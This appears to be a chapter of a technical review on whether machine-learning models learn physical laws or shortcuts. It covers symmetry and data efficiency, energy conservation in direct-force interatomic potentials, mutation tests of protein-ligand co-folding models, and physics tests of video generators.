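Halving the error is a large advantage, because the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much compute to do the same. But Brehmer and colleagues measured compute by counting idealised operations. Two models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time, and their equivariant code used the hardware less efficiently. A tenfold slowdown in the equivariant model would cancel most of its advantage.

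### How much data a symmetry is worth

In theory, building in a symmetry group with |G| members should reduce the data needed by a factor of |G|. For example, if the correct label stays the same under k evenly spaced rotations, an invariant network that has learned the labels in one sector of 360/k degrees has learned them everywhere, so it should need only about 1/k as many examples. The linear maps that Mohammad and colleagues studied follow this rule when the symmetry is exact. The rule cannot apply literally to a continuous group, which has infinitely many members.

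In *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, Adly (2026) tested the prediction on points in a ring around the origin. A point at angle θ is positive if cos(kθ) > 0, so positive and negative sectors alternate around the ring. Adly compared an ordinary network with an invariant one, which averages its output over k rotated copies of the point. For each type, and for values of k from 1 to 12, Adly looked for the smallest training set with which at least three of five networks reached 80 percent accuracy. A larger k also makes the pattern finer and harder to learn, so Adly divided the number of examples the ordinary network needed by the number the invariant network needed. The theory predicts that this ratio grows as k^r, with an exchange rate r of 1.

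The estimate was 1.28. With k = 12, the ordinary network needed 6,400 examples and the invariant network needed 400, a ratio of 16. The data are compatible with a factor of |G| but don't confirm it, because the estimate is very uncertain. Its 95 percent interval was 0.92 to 2.05 when Adly allowed only for the choice of group sizes. A replication that also allowed for variation between training runs gave an interval of −0.63 to 1.72, which includes no benefit. The training-set sizes doubled at each step, and a repeat with smaller steps gave an estimate of −0.82, with an interval of −4.82 to 1.71. Adly had also chosen this measure after seeing the first results.

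A control with the wrong group gave a clearer result. This network averaged over the same number of copies but spaced them at 0.7 times the correct angle. With k = 2, for example, it averaged its outputs at 0 and 126 degrees, where the labels are opposite. Its exchange rate was −0.77. The difference between the correct and wrong groups was 1.97, with an interval from 0.79 to 3.26. The benefit therefore depends on the right symmetry and does not come from averaging alone. The wrong constraint may also have been worse than none, but this is less certain because the interval for −0.77 runs from −1.93 to 1.48.

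### Why the comparisons disagree

Saving a constant factor of data lowers a scaling curve without making it steeper. Suppose the error falls with the number of examples D as B/D^β, and the symmetry makes each example worth m ordinary ones. The error becomes

B / (mD)^β = m^(−β) × B / D^β

The ratio between the two errors is then the same at every scale, which resembles what Brehmer and colleagues found. This does not explain the steeper curves that Ngo and Ravanbakhsh report. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that rotation accounts for only three dimensions, while a molecule of n atoms has about 3n coordinates, so removing the redundant dimensions is unlikely to explain such a large change in slope. A steeper curve is also not necessarily lower at every scale. Lippmann and Hamprecht report that one form of built-in equivariance improves faster with data than augmentation, but that augmentation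 can be more accurate on small datasets.

The value of augmentation depends on how often training repeats each example. Rotated copies add little when there is an almost unlimited supply of new examples in random orientations. Brehmer and colleagues found no benefit from augmentation in a single pass, but when they trained for thousands of passes on a small dataset, it made the ordinary transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1 percent of their data for 100 passes, and the unconstrained network overfitted without augmentation. Augmentation restored its earlier exponent of about 0.14, but eSEN's advantage still grew with compute.

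Augmentation can even waste compute when new data are available. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added five rotated copies of each example to the loss in single-pass training. The exponent for compute did not change, but each example took six times as much compute to process, which makes the error nearly 30 percent higher at a fixed compute budget.

Averaging predictions over rotations at test time can also change a comparison. Bigi and colleagues used this averaging for PET's materials benchmark, but it significantly affected only the accuracy of the predicted crystal geometries. For Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's unconstrained network, averaging lowered the error by a constant factor without changing the scaling exponent.

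In Adly's experiment, test-time averaging removed the entire difference between the augmented and invariant networks. When the augmented network received one copy of each test point, it never reached 80 percent accuracy for k of 3 or more in the main experiment. When it averaged over all k copies, it matched the invariant network exactly, because the two networks then perform the same computation. Adly's version of augmentation compared only the average output with the label during training, so the output for a single copy could be wrong. For example, outputs of 5 and −3 average to 1, which is correct for a positive label, though −3 alone is wrong. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about ordinary augmentation, which trains the output for each copy separately.

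### Equal scores and unequal obedience

All the scaling curves above measure error on data similar to the training data. A network can do well on this measure without obeying the symmetry elsewhere, as the shortcut 2xy does when the data lie on the line y = x. Adding data slightly off the line would barely help, because if x and y differed by 0.01, the shortcut would be wrong by only 0.0001, and replacing it with the correct rule would hardly improve the test score.

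Vadgama, Islam and colleagues (2025) showed how large the difference can be in *Probing Equivariance and Symmetry Breaking in Convolutional Networks*. They built Rapidash, an architecture that lets researchers change the symmetry constraints while keeping the rest of the design similar. In one task, models labelled the parts of three-dimensional objects that all had a standard pose in training. The scores, out of 100, measure the overlap between the predicted and true parts.

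| Network | Objects in the standard pose | Rotated objects |
|---|---|---|
| Translation symmetry only | 85.2 | 31.6 |
| Translation and rotation symmetry | 84.3 | 84.2 |
| Translation and rotation symmetry, with the object's pose as an extra input | 85.4 | 85.4 |

Testing only objects in the standard pose would slightly favour the first network over the second. Making the first network wider left its score on rotated objects between 31 and 33. Augmentation would probably have narrowed the gap, but training on the same poses did not require a larger network to learn the symmetry. The third network's results suggest that engineers can let a network use orientation information without giving up equivariance, if they know the pose.

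The same thing happened when the networks predicted human motion. In familiar orientations, the error was 5.6 without rotation symmetry and 5.4 with it. On rotated data, the error without rotation symmetry rose to 52.7, while the error with it stayed at 5.4.

PET was much closer to rotation symmetry, but its small errors could still have visible effects. Bigi and colleagues used it to relax a titanium crystal, moving the atoms and adjusting the crystal's dimensions until the forces and stresses vanished. They started from a cubic structure that is symmetric but unstable at low temperatures. An exactly equivariant model predicts no force that would break this symmetry, so the crystal stays cubic. PET predicted slightly different stresses along different axes, and the crystal relaxed into a very different structure. Averaging over rotations delayed this but did not prevent it. Bigi and colleagues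 consider such departures harmless and possibly useful, since the starting structure was unstable, but they warn that automated software may misidentify the crystal's symmetry.

They also relaxed 256,963 other crystal structures. Of these, 70 percent kept their original symmetry at a tolerance of 0.01 ångström, and 88 percent did at 0.1 ångström. For a version of PET that predicts forces directly, and so need not conserve energy, the figures were 16 and 81 percent. Averaging over rotations and reflections raised the 16 percent to 77 percent.

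Even a model that obeys every symmetry can have a low test error and produce badly wrong simulations. Ananth and Yue (2026), in *On the Theoretical Limits of Learning Unconstrained Interatomic Potentials*, proved this with an extreme case built from a simple model of a crystal. They added a false well to the energy function in a region that the real crystal almost never visits. Test configurations almost never fall there, so the average errors in energy and force become exponentially small as the number of atoms grows. But a simulation that starts in the well stays trapped for an exponentially long time. They proved a similar result for simulations that start from training configurations on which the model's energies and forces are exactly right.

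These are worst cases, and Ananth and Yue do not claim that any existing model fails this way. They show that, under further assumptions, a model can respect rotation, translation, reflection and the swapping of identical atoms and still settle into a badly wrong distribution of configurations.

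## Energy conservation in models of atomic forces

A molecular dynamics simulation computes the forces on a group of atoms, moves the atoms a tiny step, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. If the atoms exchange no energy with their surroundings, their total energy should stay constant. A model that breaks this law can still do well on the usual test, which averages the force error over separate snapshots.

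### Two ways to predict forces

A conservative model predicts the potential energy E and computes the forces as its negative gradient, F = −∇E. Like the Hamiltonian networks described earlier, it conserves its learned energy whatever its weights are, because the atoms' kinetic energy rises exactly as fast as their predicted potential energy falls.

A direct-force model outputs the force on each atom without computing the gradient of an energy, so its forces may not correspond to any energy. It is faster because, as Bigi, Langer and Ceriotti (2025) explain in *The dark side of the forces*, computing the gradient requires a backward pass through the network, and a prediction then typically takes two to three times as much compute. They built direct and conservative versions of PET, the transformer for atoms from the previous section. On 192 atoms of water, the direct version took 8.6 milliseconds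 per step and the conservative version took 19.4.

### A force that adds energy on every loop

Suppose a spring pulls a particle towards the origin of a plane with the force (−x, −y), which is the negative gradient of (x² + y²)/2. A direct-force model predicts

F = (−x − εy, −y + εx), with ε = 0.01

The error is 1 percent of the true force everywhere and always points sideways, in the anticlockwise direction. When a particle moves anticlockwise round the unit circle, the true force does no work, but the error pushes the particle forward with a force of 0.01 over a distance of 2π, which adds 0.063 units of energy per trip. A particle of mass 1 circling at this distance has a total energy of 1, so it gains about 6 percent per trip. The gain grows with the size of the circle, and the energy doubles after about 11 trips.

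A second model might predict (−1.01x, −1.01y). Its force error is also 1 percent everywhere, so the two models get the same test score. But its forces are the negative gradient of 0.505(x² + y²), so they do no net work on any closed loop. The particle moves about 0.5 percent too fast but never gains energy.

The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the forces with respect to the positions, distinguishes the two models. If the forces come from a smooth energy, each entry is a second derivative of that energy. The order of differentiation doesn't matter, so the matrix must be symmetric. Bigi and colleagues measure the asymmetry as

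λ = ‖J_anti‖ / ‖J‖, where J_anti = (J − Jᵀ)/2

Here ‖J‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. λ is 0 for conservative forces and 1 for forces with no conservative part. For the first model, J has rows (−1, −ε) and (ε, −1), so

λ = √2 ε / √(2 + 2ε²) ≈ 0.01

The tester can also add up the work around a closed loop, or run a simulation at constant energy and look for drift. These tests can give different results. If the error were instead 0.001 sin(1000y) in the x direction, it would vary so rapidly that λ could reach 0.41, but a trip round the unit circle could add at most 0.004 units of energy because the error never exceeds 0.001.

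Computing the whole Jacobian is slow for a large system, since N atoms have 3N coordinates. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) avoid this by choosing two random directions u and v and comparing u·(Jv) with v·(Ju), which are equal if J is symmetric. The number of force evaluations this comparison needs does not depend on the number of atoms.

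### Why augmentation does not teach conservation

Augmenting the training data with rotated structures can teach a model how forces rotate, because a rotated structure with its forces rotated to match is another correct training example. *ADAPT* (Dramko, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) trained a direct-force transformer on silicon crystals with defects. Without augmentation, the model's total test error was 4.32 on structures in their original orientation and 121.67 on randomly rotated ones. With augmentation and four times as many passes through the data, the errors were 4.17 and 3.49, respectively.

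Conservation provides no such extra examples. It limits how the forces may change between neighbouring arrangements of the atoms, and no transformation of a single labelled example expresses that limit. In the spring example, rotating the particle's position rotates the first model's force by the same angle, so the model is exactly equivariant under rotation even though it does not conserve energy. Its error is the same size on every rotated copy, so adding those copies to the training set would not help to single out the sideways push.

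Engineers could add λ to the loss function, but Bigi and colleagues point out that computing the Jacobian needed for λ takes up to 3N evaluations per structure. Another option is to train a direct-force model alongside a conservative one and penalise differences between them. Direct-force models also learn some conservation without special training, because the forces in their training data are conservative.

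### Simulations of water

Bigi and colleagues trained both versions of PET on the same dataset of liquid water. The average force error was 19.4 meV/Å for the conservative version and 24.8 meV/Å for the direct one. This difference is noticeable, but it is a poor predictor of how the two behave in a simulation.

At constant energy, the temperature in the conservative simulation fluctuated around its starting value, while in the direct-force simulation it rose by about 7,000 billion degrees per second. A simulation step usually lasts about a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) or less, and the temperature rises only about 0.007 degrees in a one-femtosecond step. At that rate, water that starts at 300 kelvin would reach 600 kelvin within about 43,000 such steps. A small error that keeps adding energy can therefore ruin a long simulation, and a test on single snapshots does not measure whether energy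 accumulates.

The researchers also tested two general-purpose models, ORB and Equiformer, and a simpler network called SOAP-BPNN. All the models in this table predict forces directly:

| Model | λ | Work around one loop (meV) | Heating at constant energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET, direct version | 0.004 | 132 | About 7,000 billion degrees per second |
| ORB | 0.015 | 15 | About ten times as fast |
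| Equiformer | 0.017 | −241 | Similar to PET |
| SOAP-BPNN, direct version | 0.032 | −410 | Much faster still |

The loop test rotated and deformed one water molecule and returned it to its starting position while the other atoms stayed fixed. Equiformer failed even though it is equivariant under rotation. This test used a larger version of Equiformer than the other tests did. ORB had not been trained on this water dataset, which puts it at a disadvantage against PET.

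Neither λ nor the loop test reliably predicts the heating. ORB's forces did the least work around the loop, but its simulation heated ten times as fast as PET's. Equiformer had a slightly higher λ than ORB, but its simulation heated much more slowly. The work depends on the loop, and λ measures the asymmetry at a point without showing whether its effects cancel as the atoms move. Both tests can prove that forces are not conservative, but only a simulation shows how much this matters for a particular use.

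### Controlling the temperature

Many simulations use a thermostat, an algorithm that adds or removes energy to keep the temperature constant. The thermostat can also remove the energy that a direct-force model wrongly adds. *Specialized machine learning force fields for materials dynamics* (2026) notes that energy conservation alone is then the wrong test, and that the simulation has to meet other requirements.

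A local thermostat applies friction and random kicks to each atom separately. With weak coupling, the direct version of PET settled 12.8 kelvin above the target of 300 kelvin. Making the coupling 100 times stronger reduced the excess to 0.1 kelvin, but the friction also slowed molecular diffusion by a factor of about five. The simulation then needs more steps to explore the same range of arrangements, which cancels the speed advantage of direct forces.

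A global thermostat rescales all the velocities together, so it disturbs the motion less. But it controls only the overall temperature. At equilibrium, hydrogen and oxygen atoms should have the same temperature. Under a strong global thermostat, Bigi and colleagues measured these departures from 300 kelvin:

| Model | All atoms | Hydrogen | Oxygen |
|---|---|---|---|
| PET, conservative | +0.1 | −0.4 | +1.0 |
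| PET, direct | +0.3 | −4.4 | +9.9 |
| ORB | +1.0 | +36.2 | −70 |

With ORB, the hydrogen was 36.2 degrees too hot and the oxygen 70 degrees too cold. Water has two hydrogen atoms for every oxygen atom, so these errors almost cancel in the average, which is off by (2 × 36.2 − 70)/3, or less than 1 degree. Someone who checked only the overall temperature would see almost no sign that the hydrogen was more than 100 degrees hotter than the oxygen.

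The same thing can happen if a program rescales the velocities at every step to keep the total energy constant. When Bigi and colleagues tried this with another direct-force model, the energy no longer drifted, but the two elements still had clearly different temperatures. Holding the total energy constant therefore removes the drift that a tester would look for without correcting the faulty forces.

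### How close direct-force models can come

More accurate direct-force models usually drift less in energy, and Bigi and colleagues expect some of these problems to shrink as datasets and models grow. In *How simple can you go?*, Eissler, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) relied on training alone. Their model, MD-ET, is a transformer with neither rotation symmetry nor energy conservation built in, trained on about 30 million molecular structures. They used it to simulate eight alkanes, chains of one to eight carbon atoms with attached hydrogen, under conditions where total energy should stay constant. MD-ET approximately conserved energy for some of the small molecules, but larger ones tended to heat up until the simulation became unstable.

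Rounding caused part of the problem. When the researchers ran the same trained network with more digits of precision, six of the eight simulations remained stable. All eight remained stable when the researchers also rotated the molecule at random before each prediction and rotated the forces back afterwards. MD-ET's forces had a slight bias that depended on the molecule's orientation. In an ordinary simulation the orientation changes slowly, so the same bias acts for many consecutive steps. Random rotation makes the errors vary from step to step, so they largely cancel. If each step contributes an error of size e, a million errors in the same direction add up to 1,000,000e, whereas a million independent errors typically add up to about 1,000e.

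These remedies did not work for many other molecules. λ was also slightly lower for larger structures, even though their simulations were harder to keep stable, so it again did not predict drift. However, MD-ET did well at constant temperature. In 50-nanosecond simulations of a small biological molecule, Eissler and colleagues found no significant difference between the results from direct and conservative versions of the network. They suggest that a thermostat may be enough when the drift is slow, but consider their evidence too limited for a general conclusion.

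Direct-force models still did badly in Hänseroth and Dreßler's October 2026 comparison of 64 pretrained models. One test compared the force on an atom with the slope of the predicted energy as the atom moved along a bond. The best direct-force model scored 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It was a version of ORB-v3, a successor to the ORB model in the water experiments. A conservative version with the same main network scored 0.82. Its score is below 1 at least partly because the model's limited numerical precision adds error to the test.

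### Combining direct and conservative forces

Engineers can keep most of the speed of predicting forces directly without relying on that method alone. They first train a network to predict forces directly, then fine-tune it to predict an energy whose gradient gives the forces. A PET model trained this way matched the accuracy of a conservative model trained from scratch, and took about a third of the time to train.

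In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) used the same approach to train eSEN, the equivariant model from the previous section. They trained it for 60 passes through the data with direct forces and 40 with conservative forces. The resulting model had a lower validation error than one trained for 100 passes with conservative forces, and training took 40 percent less time.

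The fine-tuned model still has to compute a gradient whenever it predicts conservative forces. To save time in a simulation, Bigi and colleagues gave PET both kinds of output. The program moves the atoms with the direct forces and adds a correction every M steps:

correction = M × (conservative force − direct force)

In the spring example with M = 8, the direct force pushes the particle sideways for eight steps, then the correction pushes it back by roughly the same total amount. The two don't cancel exactly because the particle moves in between. If conservative forces take F times as much compute as direct ones, the average compute per step falls from F to 1 + (F − 1)/M times that of direct forces alone. With F = 2 and M = 8, it falls from 2 to 1.125 times.

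Simulations with M = 8 took 18 or 19 percent longer than direct-force simulations, while fully conservative ones took over 90 percent longer. With M = 8, the energy did not drift, and hydrogen and oxygen were both within about 0.1 degrees of the target temperature under the global thermostat. With M = 16, the temperature drifted again because the widely spaced corrections interacted with the fast vibrations of the atoms. *Faster Molecular Dynamics with Neural Network Potentials via Distilled Multiple Time-Stepping* (2026) extends the method with a separate direct-force model trained to imitate the conservative one.

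### When conservative forces are not enough

Computing forces as a gradient guarantees conservation only if the energy is smooth and the simulation steps are short enough. Some models save time by considering only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours. When one atom moves closer than another and replaces it on that list, the predicted energy can jump, say by 0.01 units. The forces just before and after the jump do not include it, so the kinetic energy does not change to compensate. The total energy is then wrong by 0.01 units, and later jumps add to the error.

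Fu and colleagues trained versions of eSEN, changing one design choice at a time. The versions' average force errors on a dataset of inorganic materials were almost the same: 43.96 meV/Å for the standard model, 43.62 for a direct-force version and 44.11 for a version with a limit on neighbours. Of the three, only the standard model conserved energy in simulations of unfamiliar materials. *From Evaluation to Design* (2026) reports that energy also drifted in another conservative model, and that the drift stopped when the researchers made the choice of neighbours vary smoothly.

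For smooth energies, Fu and colleagues cite a bound on the drift:

|E(T) − E(0)| ≤ CΔt² + C_N Δtᴺ T

Here Δt is the step length, T is the length of the simulation, and C and C_N are constants. N depends on how many derivatives of the energy are continuous and bounded. The first term allows a small fluctuation that does not grow with time. The second grows with T, but it is tiny for short steps if N is large. A discontinuous energy function does not satisfy the conditions for the bound.

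*The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics* (2026) points out that a model can also conserve its learned energy exactly while the true energy changes. In the spring example, a particle oscillating through the origin under the force (−1.01x, −1.01y) conserves its learned energy, but its true energy falls by 0.005 as it moves from the origin to a distance of 1, then recovers on the way back. This change is harmless, but a learned energy that is badly wrong in some region can cause a much larger failure.

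Hänseroth and Dreßler found such a case when they fine-tuned a conservative model on 572 examples of molybdenum disulfide with missing sulfur atoms. Of the three fine-tuned versions, the one trained by updating all the weights had the lowest force error, 0.055 eV/Å, and it correctly predicted the energy barrier that the training was meant to capture. They then used it to simulate a crystal made of rings of sulfur atoms, with a thermostat set to 300 kelvin. The temperature rose to nearly 2,000 kelvin within 100 steps, and the simulation broke down at step 140. The original model and the other two versions, which were fine-tuned with more restrictive methods, completed all 10,000 steps.

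The failed model still passed the tests of rotation symmetry and conservation to numerical precision, because its architecture guarantees both. It failed other tests, including one of whether the interaction among three atoms fades as one of them moves away. The fine-tuning data did not constrain the energy in such arrangements, and the held-out test data came from the same narrow source.

### When conservation matters less

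Conservation is less important for relaxation, in which a program moves atoms until the forces on them vanish, because the goal is the right final structure and the energy along the way is of little interest. Dramko and colleagues designed ADAPT, a direct-force model, for relaxing defects in silicon and do not recommend it for general molecular dynamics. Its force error was 0.0126 eV/Å, compared with 0.0161 for MACE, a conservative model trained on the same data. On a measure of how far the relaxed atoms were from their correct positions, ADAPT scored 6.73 and MACE 12.59 (lower is better). Training ADAPT's force model took 3 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 136 for MACE. These results show that a direct-force model can be the better choice for a specific task, but not that dropping conservation caused the improvement, since the two architectures differ in many ways.

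Relaxation with direct forces can still fail, because forces that do net work around a loop may keep pushing the atoms without reaching zero. With a strict stopping rule, Bigi and colleagues relaxed 9 percent of their liquid-water structures with ORB, compared with 83 and 88 percent with two conservative general-purpose models. The two versions of PET were much closer, at 52 percent with direct forces and 58 percent with conservative ones. ADAPT's users can tolerate an imperfect result because they usually finish the relaxation with a quantum calculation.

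In their November 2026 review, *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials*, Lysogorskiy, Bochkarev and Drautz likewise conclude that the choice depends on the application. They consider direct forces sufficient for some relaxations, though with no guarantee that the atoms will settle, and warn that the lack of energy conservation affects many other properties computed from simulations.

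## Tests with inputs that separate the law from familiar cases

A test can distinguish a law from a shortcut only on inputs where the two give different answers. At (√2, 0), for example, the rule x² + y² gives 2 and the shortcut 2xy gives 0. The tester should write down both predictions before running the network. An output of 0 is evidence for this shortcut, and an output of 1.3 counts against both. Without predictions fixed in advance, almost any output is easy to explain as a partial success.

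Outside toy examples, the tester has to guess which shortcut a model is likely to have learned. The tester also has to know what the law predicts for a case that perhaps nobody has observed.

### Blocking a protein's binding site

A protein is a folded chain of amino acids, which chemists call residues. Many drugs are small molecules that work by binding to a pocket on a protein's surface. Co-folding models, such as AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1, Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom, predict the protein's shape together with the position of the small molecule, or ligand. On a common benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81 percent of ligands within 2 ångströms of their true position, compared with 38 percent for the best earlier method.

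A ligand stays in a protein's pocket if it fits and attractive forces hold it there. A model could learn this physics, or it could score well by recognising the protein and putting the ligand where similar ligands sit in similar proteins. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) separated these possibilities by changing only the residues around the pocket, so that the ligand should leave. The rest of the protein stays recognisable, so a model relying on recognition would still put the ligand in the same position.

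Their main example was CDK2, a human enzyme that binds the molecule ATP. They made three versions of it, each replacing the 11 residues whose side chains came within 3.5 ångströms of the ATP. The first version used glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove most of the contacts. The second used phenylalanine, which has a bulky ring that fills the pocket. The third replaced each residue with one of very different size and polarity. They also ran conventional physical simulations to estimate how often ATP would stay bound.

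| Pocket residues | Probability that ATP stays bound in simulation | Predictions of the four models |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.61 | All place ATP correctly or nearly so, with errors from 0.2 to 2.2 ångströms |
| All glycine | 0.42 | All keep ATP in essentially the same place |
| All phenylalanine | 0.00 | Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom keep ATP fully inside the pocket; the other two shift it but still favour the pocket |
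| Dissimilar residues | 0.00 | All keep ATP in the pocket, with little change of position |

The glycine version is a weak test because the simulation still placed ATP in the pocket 42 percent of the time. The other two versions clearly separate physics from the shortcut, and the predictions mostly matched the shortcut. In several predictions, ligand atoms overlapped protein atoms.

The models' training data included CDK2 with ATP, so Masters and colleagues repeated the test on MEK1 with a drug, a structure the training data did not include. Three of the models placed the drug correctly and kept it in nearly the same position after all three changes, so they were not just reproducing one stored structure. RoseTTAFold All-Atom failed to place the drug correctly even in the original protein.

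Masters and colleagues also ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 other complexes. It kept the ligand in place after the pocket changed in more than half of the complexes it had originally predicted correctly. Its confidence score was little help in identifying these cases. Among predictions with a confidence above 80, 78 percent were correct for the original proteins, and between 42 and 52 percent still had the ligand in the original position after the changes. These figures are weaker evidence than the CDK2 results because the reported simulations cover only CDK2 and one other protein, so some of the 285 ligands might really have stayed bound.

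The other simulated protein was an enzyme that binds glucose. The researchers changed this ligand by adding methyl groups, which weaken its hydrogen bonding and take up space. In the simulations, the probability that glucose stayed bound fell from 0.91 to 0.81 with one methyl group, 0.06 with two and 0 with three. AlphaFold 3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom moved the ligand out gradually, while Boltz-1 still placed it close to the original site after every addition. Chai-1 moved it out completely after the first methyl group. Masters and colleagues count this as the expected response, but in their own simulations the ligand usually stayed bound with one methyl group. A change in the right direction is weak evidence unless the tester has also predicted when it should happen.

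A third experiment replaced ATP's negatively charged phosphates with positively charged groups, which the positively charged pocket should repel. In the simulations, these ligands never occupied ATP's original position. Chai-1 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom hardly moved the ligand even at a charge of +3, while AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 moved it partly out of the pocket.

The models' inputs may be one cause. Besides the protein's own sequence, most co-folding models receive related sequences and known structures of related proteins. The search for these probably returns the same results after 11 residues are changed, so much of the input stays the same. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Chai-1 kept ATP in the pocket in every version, and *Assessing the potential of deep learning for protein–ligand docking* reports that Chai-1's accuracy, unlike AlphaFold 3's, does not depend heavily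 on the related sequences.

### Familiar and unfamiliar complexes

Another approach is to test models on real, unaltered complexes that differ from the training data. Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, collected 2,600 complexes that became public after September 2021, when the models' training data ended. For each one, they found the most similar training complex, comparing the ligand, its position in the pocket and the pocket itself. AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix were all less accurate on complexes with lower similarity to the training data.

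To check whether the unfamiliar complexes were simply harder, the researchers gave the protein's true shape to a conventional docking program, which searches for the ligand position with the best physical score. The program did about equally well at every level of similarity, so the unfamiliar complexes were no harder in physical terms. The researchers also tested the shortcut itself, using a simple program that copied the ligand's position from the closest training complex. This program came close to AlphaFold 3's accuracy on familiar complexes.

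The co-folding models usually found the right pocket but placed the ligand wrongly inside it. Boltz-2, a successor to Boltz-1 trained on over 25,000 more structures of the same kind, was not noticeably better on unfamiliar complexes. The models did better when the ligand resembled a molecule that appears in many different proteins in the training data, which suggests that they need training examples of a molecule in varied surroundings. A version of Boltz-1 that steers its output away from physically impossible structures removed most of the overlapping atoms, but its accuracy still fell in the same way as complexes became less familiar.

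*Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* (Kim, Correy and colleagues, October 2026) seems to conflict with this. It compared predictions with 489 unpublished structures of ligands bound to Mac1, part of a protein from the virus that causes COVID-19. AlphaFold 3 and Chai-1 placed about 70 percent of the ligands within 2 ångströms, Boltz-2 placed 53 percent, and a docking program placed 40 percent. AlphaFold 3's error had no meaningful relationship with a ligand's chemical similarity to the nearest one in the training data.

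The two studies are compatible because they measure similarity differently. Kim and colleagues compared only the ligands. The protein was always Mac1, and up to 326 structures of it with other ligands were public before the training cutoffs. Škrinjar and colleagues found that ligands with low chemical similarity can still sit in nearly the same position in the same pocket, and many of the Mac1 complexes would probably have counted as familiar by their measure. Most of the Mac1 ligands belonged to just four chemical families.

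The Mac1 data also include cases that separate physics from pattern matching. Some ligands make the protein change shape when they bind. AlphaFold 3 predicted only 4 of the 19 flips in part of the protein's backbone and none of the 20 loop openings, yet it often placed the ligand correctly. A method that worked out the ligand's position from its contacts with the protein would usually misplace the ligand if it had the wrong protein shape.

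Predicting where a ligand sits is also easier than predicting whether it binds. Kim and colleagues tested binding prediction on three other proteins, using molecules that laboratories had already tested. Each score below is the percent chance that a method ranks a random binder above a random non-binder, so guessing scores 50.

| Protein | AlphaFold 3's confidence | Boltz-2's predicted binding strength | Docking score |
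|---|---|---|---|
| σ₂ receptor | 56 | 84 | 79 |
| AmpC β-lactamase | 61 | 68 | 77 |
| Dopamine D4 receptor | 46 | about 71 | about 71 |

AlphaFold 3's confidence was close to useless here, although its developers did not design it to predict binding strength. Boltz-2 has a separate component for that purpose and did about as well as docking. The comparison favours docking on the whole, because a docking program had selected most of the molecules.

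Boltz-2 may have learned some of the physics. Hasyim (2026), in *What Do Co-Folding Models Learn?*, sampled many structures from it and found realistic changes of shape, but the samples were biased towards states close to the crystal structures in its training data.

It is not clear whether the data, the training objective or the architecture is to blame. *Boltz-1 as a force field* (2026) examines only the last two, by testing Boltz-1 as an interatomic potential. The model learned energies poorly, which the paper attributes to how its attention layers receive the distances between atoms. A simple change to that encoding significantly improved the learning of energies, so the architecture is at least part of the problem. But because the result concerns energies, it does not show that a model with the new encoding would pass the mutation tests.

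### Requested physics in generated video

Video models allow similar tests with simpler laws. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues reported that video models predicted motion well within the range of their training data but imitated the nearest training cases outside it. As a hypothetical example, if every ball in the training videos had a speed between 1 and 2, a model that imitates the nearest case would show a ball with a speed of 3 slowing to about 2.

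Testing a generated video is harder when nobody knows its scale or frame rate, because speeds and accelerations depend on both. Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2026), in *Principia*, avoid this problem by comparing two objects in the same clip. For example, two blocks of different mass should reach the bottom of identical ramps at the same time. If F₁ and F₂ are the quantities that should be equal, the score for most of the tests is

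S = 1 − |F₁ − F₂| / (|F₁| + |F₂|)

Six video generators had average scores between 0.15 and 0.42, although all of them scored about 0.8 on VBench, a common benchmark of visual quality. A clip still scores 0.67 if one block takes twice as long as the other, so the low averages probably reflect the many clips that scored 0 because the objects did not move in even roughly the right direction. These averages therefore do not necessarily mean that the generators follow the wrong laws.

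Some of the tests also do a poor job of separating the law from a shortcut. A solid cylinder should roll down a ramp faster than a hollow one of the same mass and radius. But even if the hollow cylinder is a thin tube, it should take only 1.15 times as long, so a video in which both roll identically would score 0.93, while real recordings of the experiment averaged 0.94.

In *PHYSWEEP*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) tested three older open generators for two shortcuts. They asked each generator to show a disk moving under a gravity described in words, then fitted a parabola to the disk's path to estimate the gravity. They treat 5 to 15 m/s² as the familiar range. If the request is for 25 m/s², a generator that follows it gives an estimate of 25, one that falls back on Earth's gravity gives 9.8, and one that imitates the nearest familiar case gives 15.

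The results fitted none of these. With one random seed, the video generator CogVideoX produced a gravity of about 11.4 m/s² for every requested value between 5 and 15 m/s². With another seed, it produced about 7.1 m/s². The seed sets the random noise from which generation starts, so the noise determined the gravity and the request had no visible effect. Averaging the two seeds would give 9.25 m/s², which looks like slightly weak Earth gravity, although neither seed produced that value.

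The measurement was reliable, since the same procedure recovered the correct values from simulated videos almost perfectly. The evidence about the generators is thinner. Many clips had no motion that the program could track, and of the five cases with enough data to estimate how the output changed with the request, only one gave an estimate precise enough to establish that the effect was close to zero. Some disks did follow almost perfect parabolas, as constant gravity requires, but with the wrong value of gravity.

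### A lamp in an earthquake

In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) designed a test that separates these kinds of failure. They fine-tuned six pretrained video models to predict how a hanging lamp moves when an earthquake shakes the ceiling. Given the first frame and the ceiling's motion, each model generated 12 seconds of video in 2-second windows, with each new window continuing from the last 2 seconds of the model's own output. Training used 5,206 simulated videos, and the loss measured only how closely the output matched the video, with no term for any physical law.

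The lamp's angle θ follows the equation

θ″ + 2ζωθ′ + ω² sin θ = −(u″/L) cos θ

Here u is the position of the ceiling, L is the effective length of the pendulum, ω² = g/L, and ζ = 0.005 is a small amount of damping.

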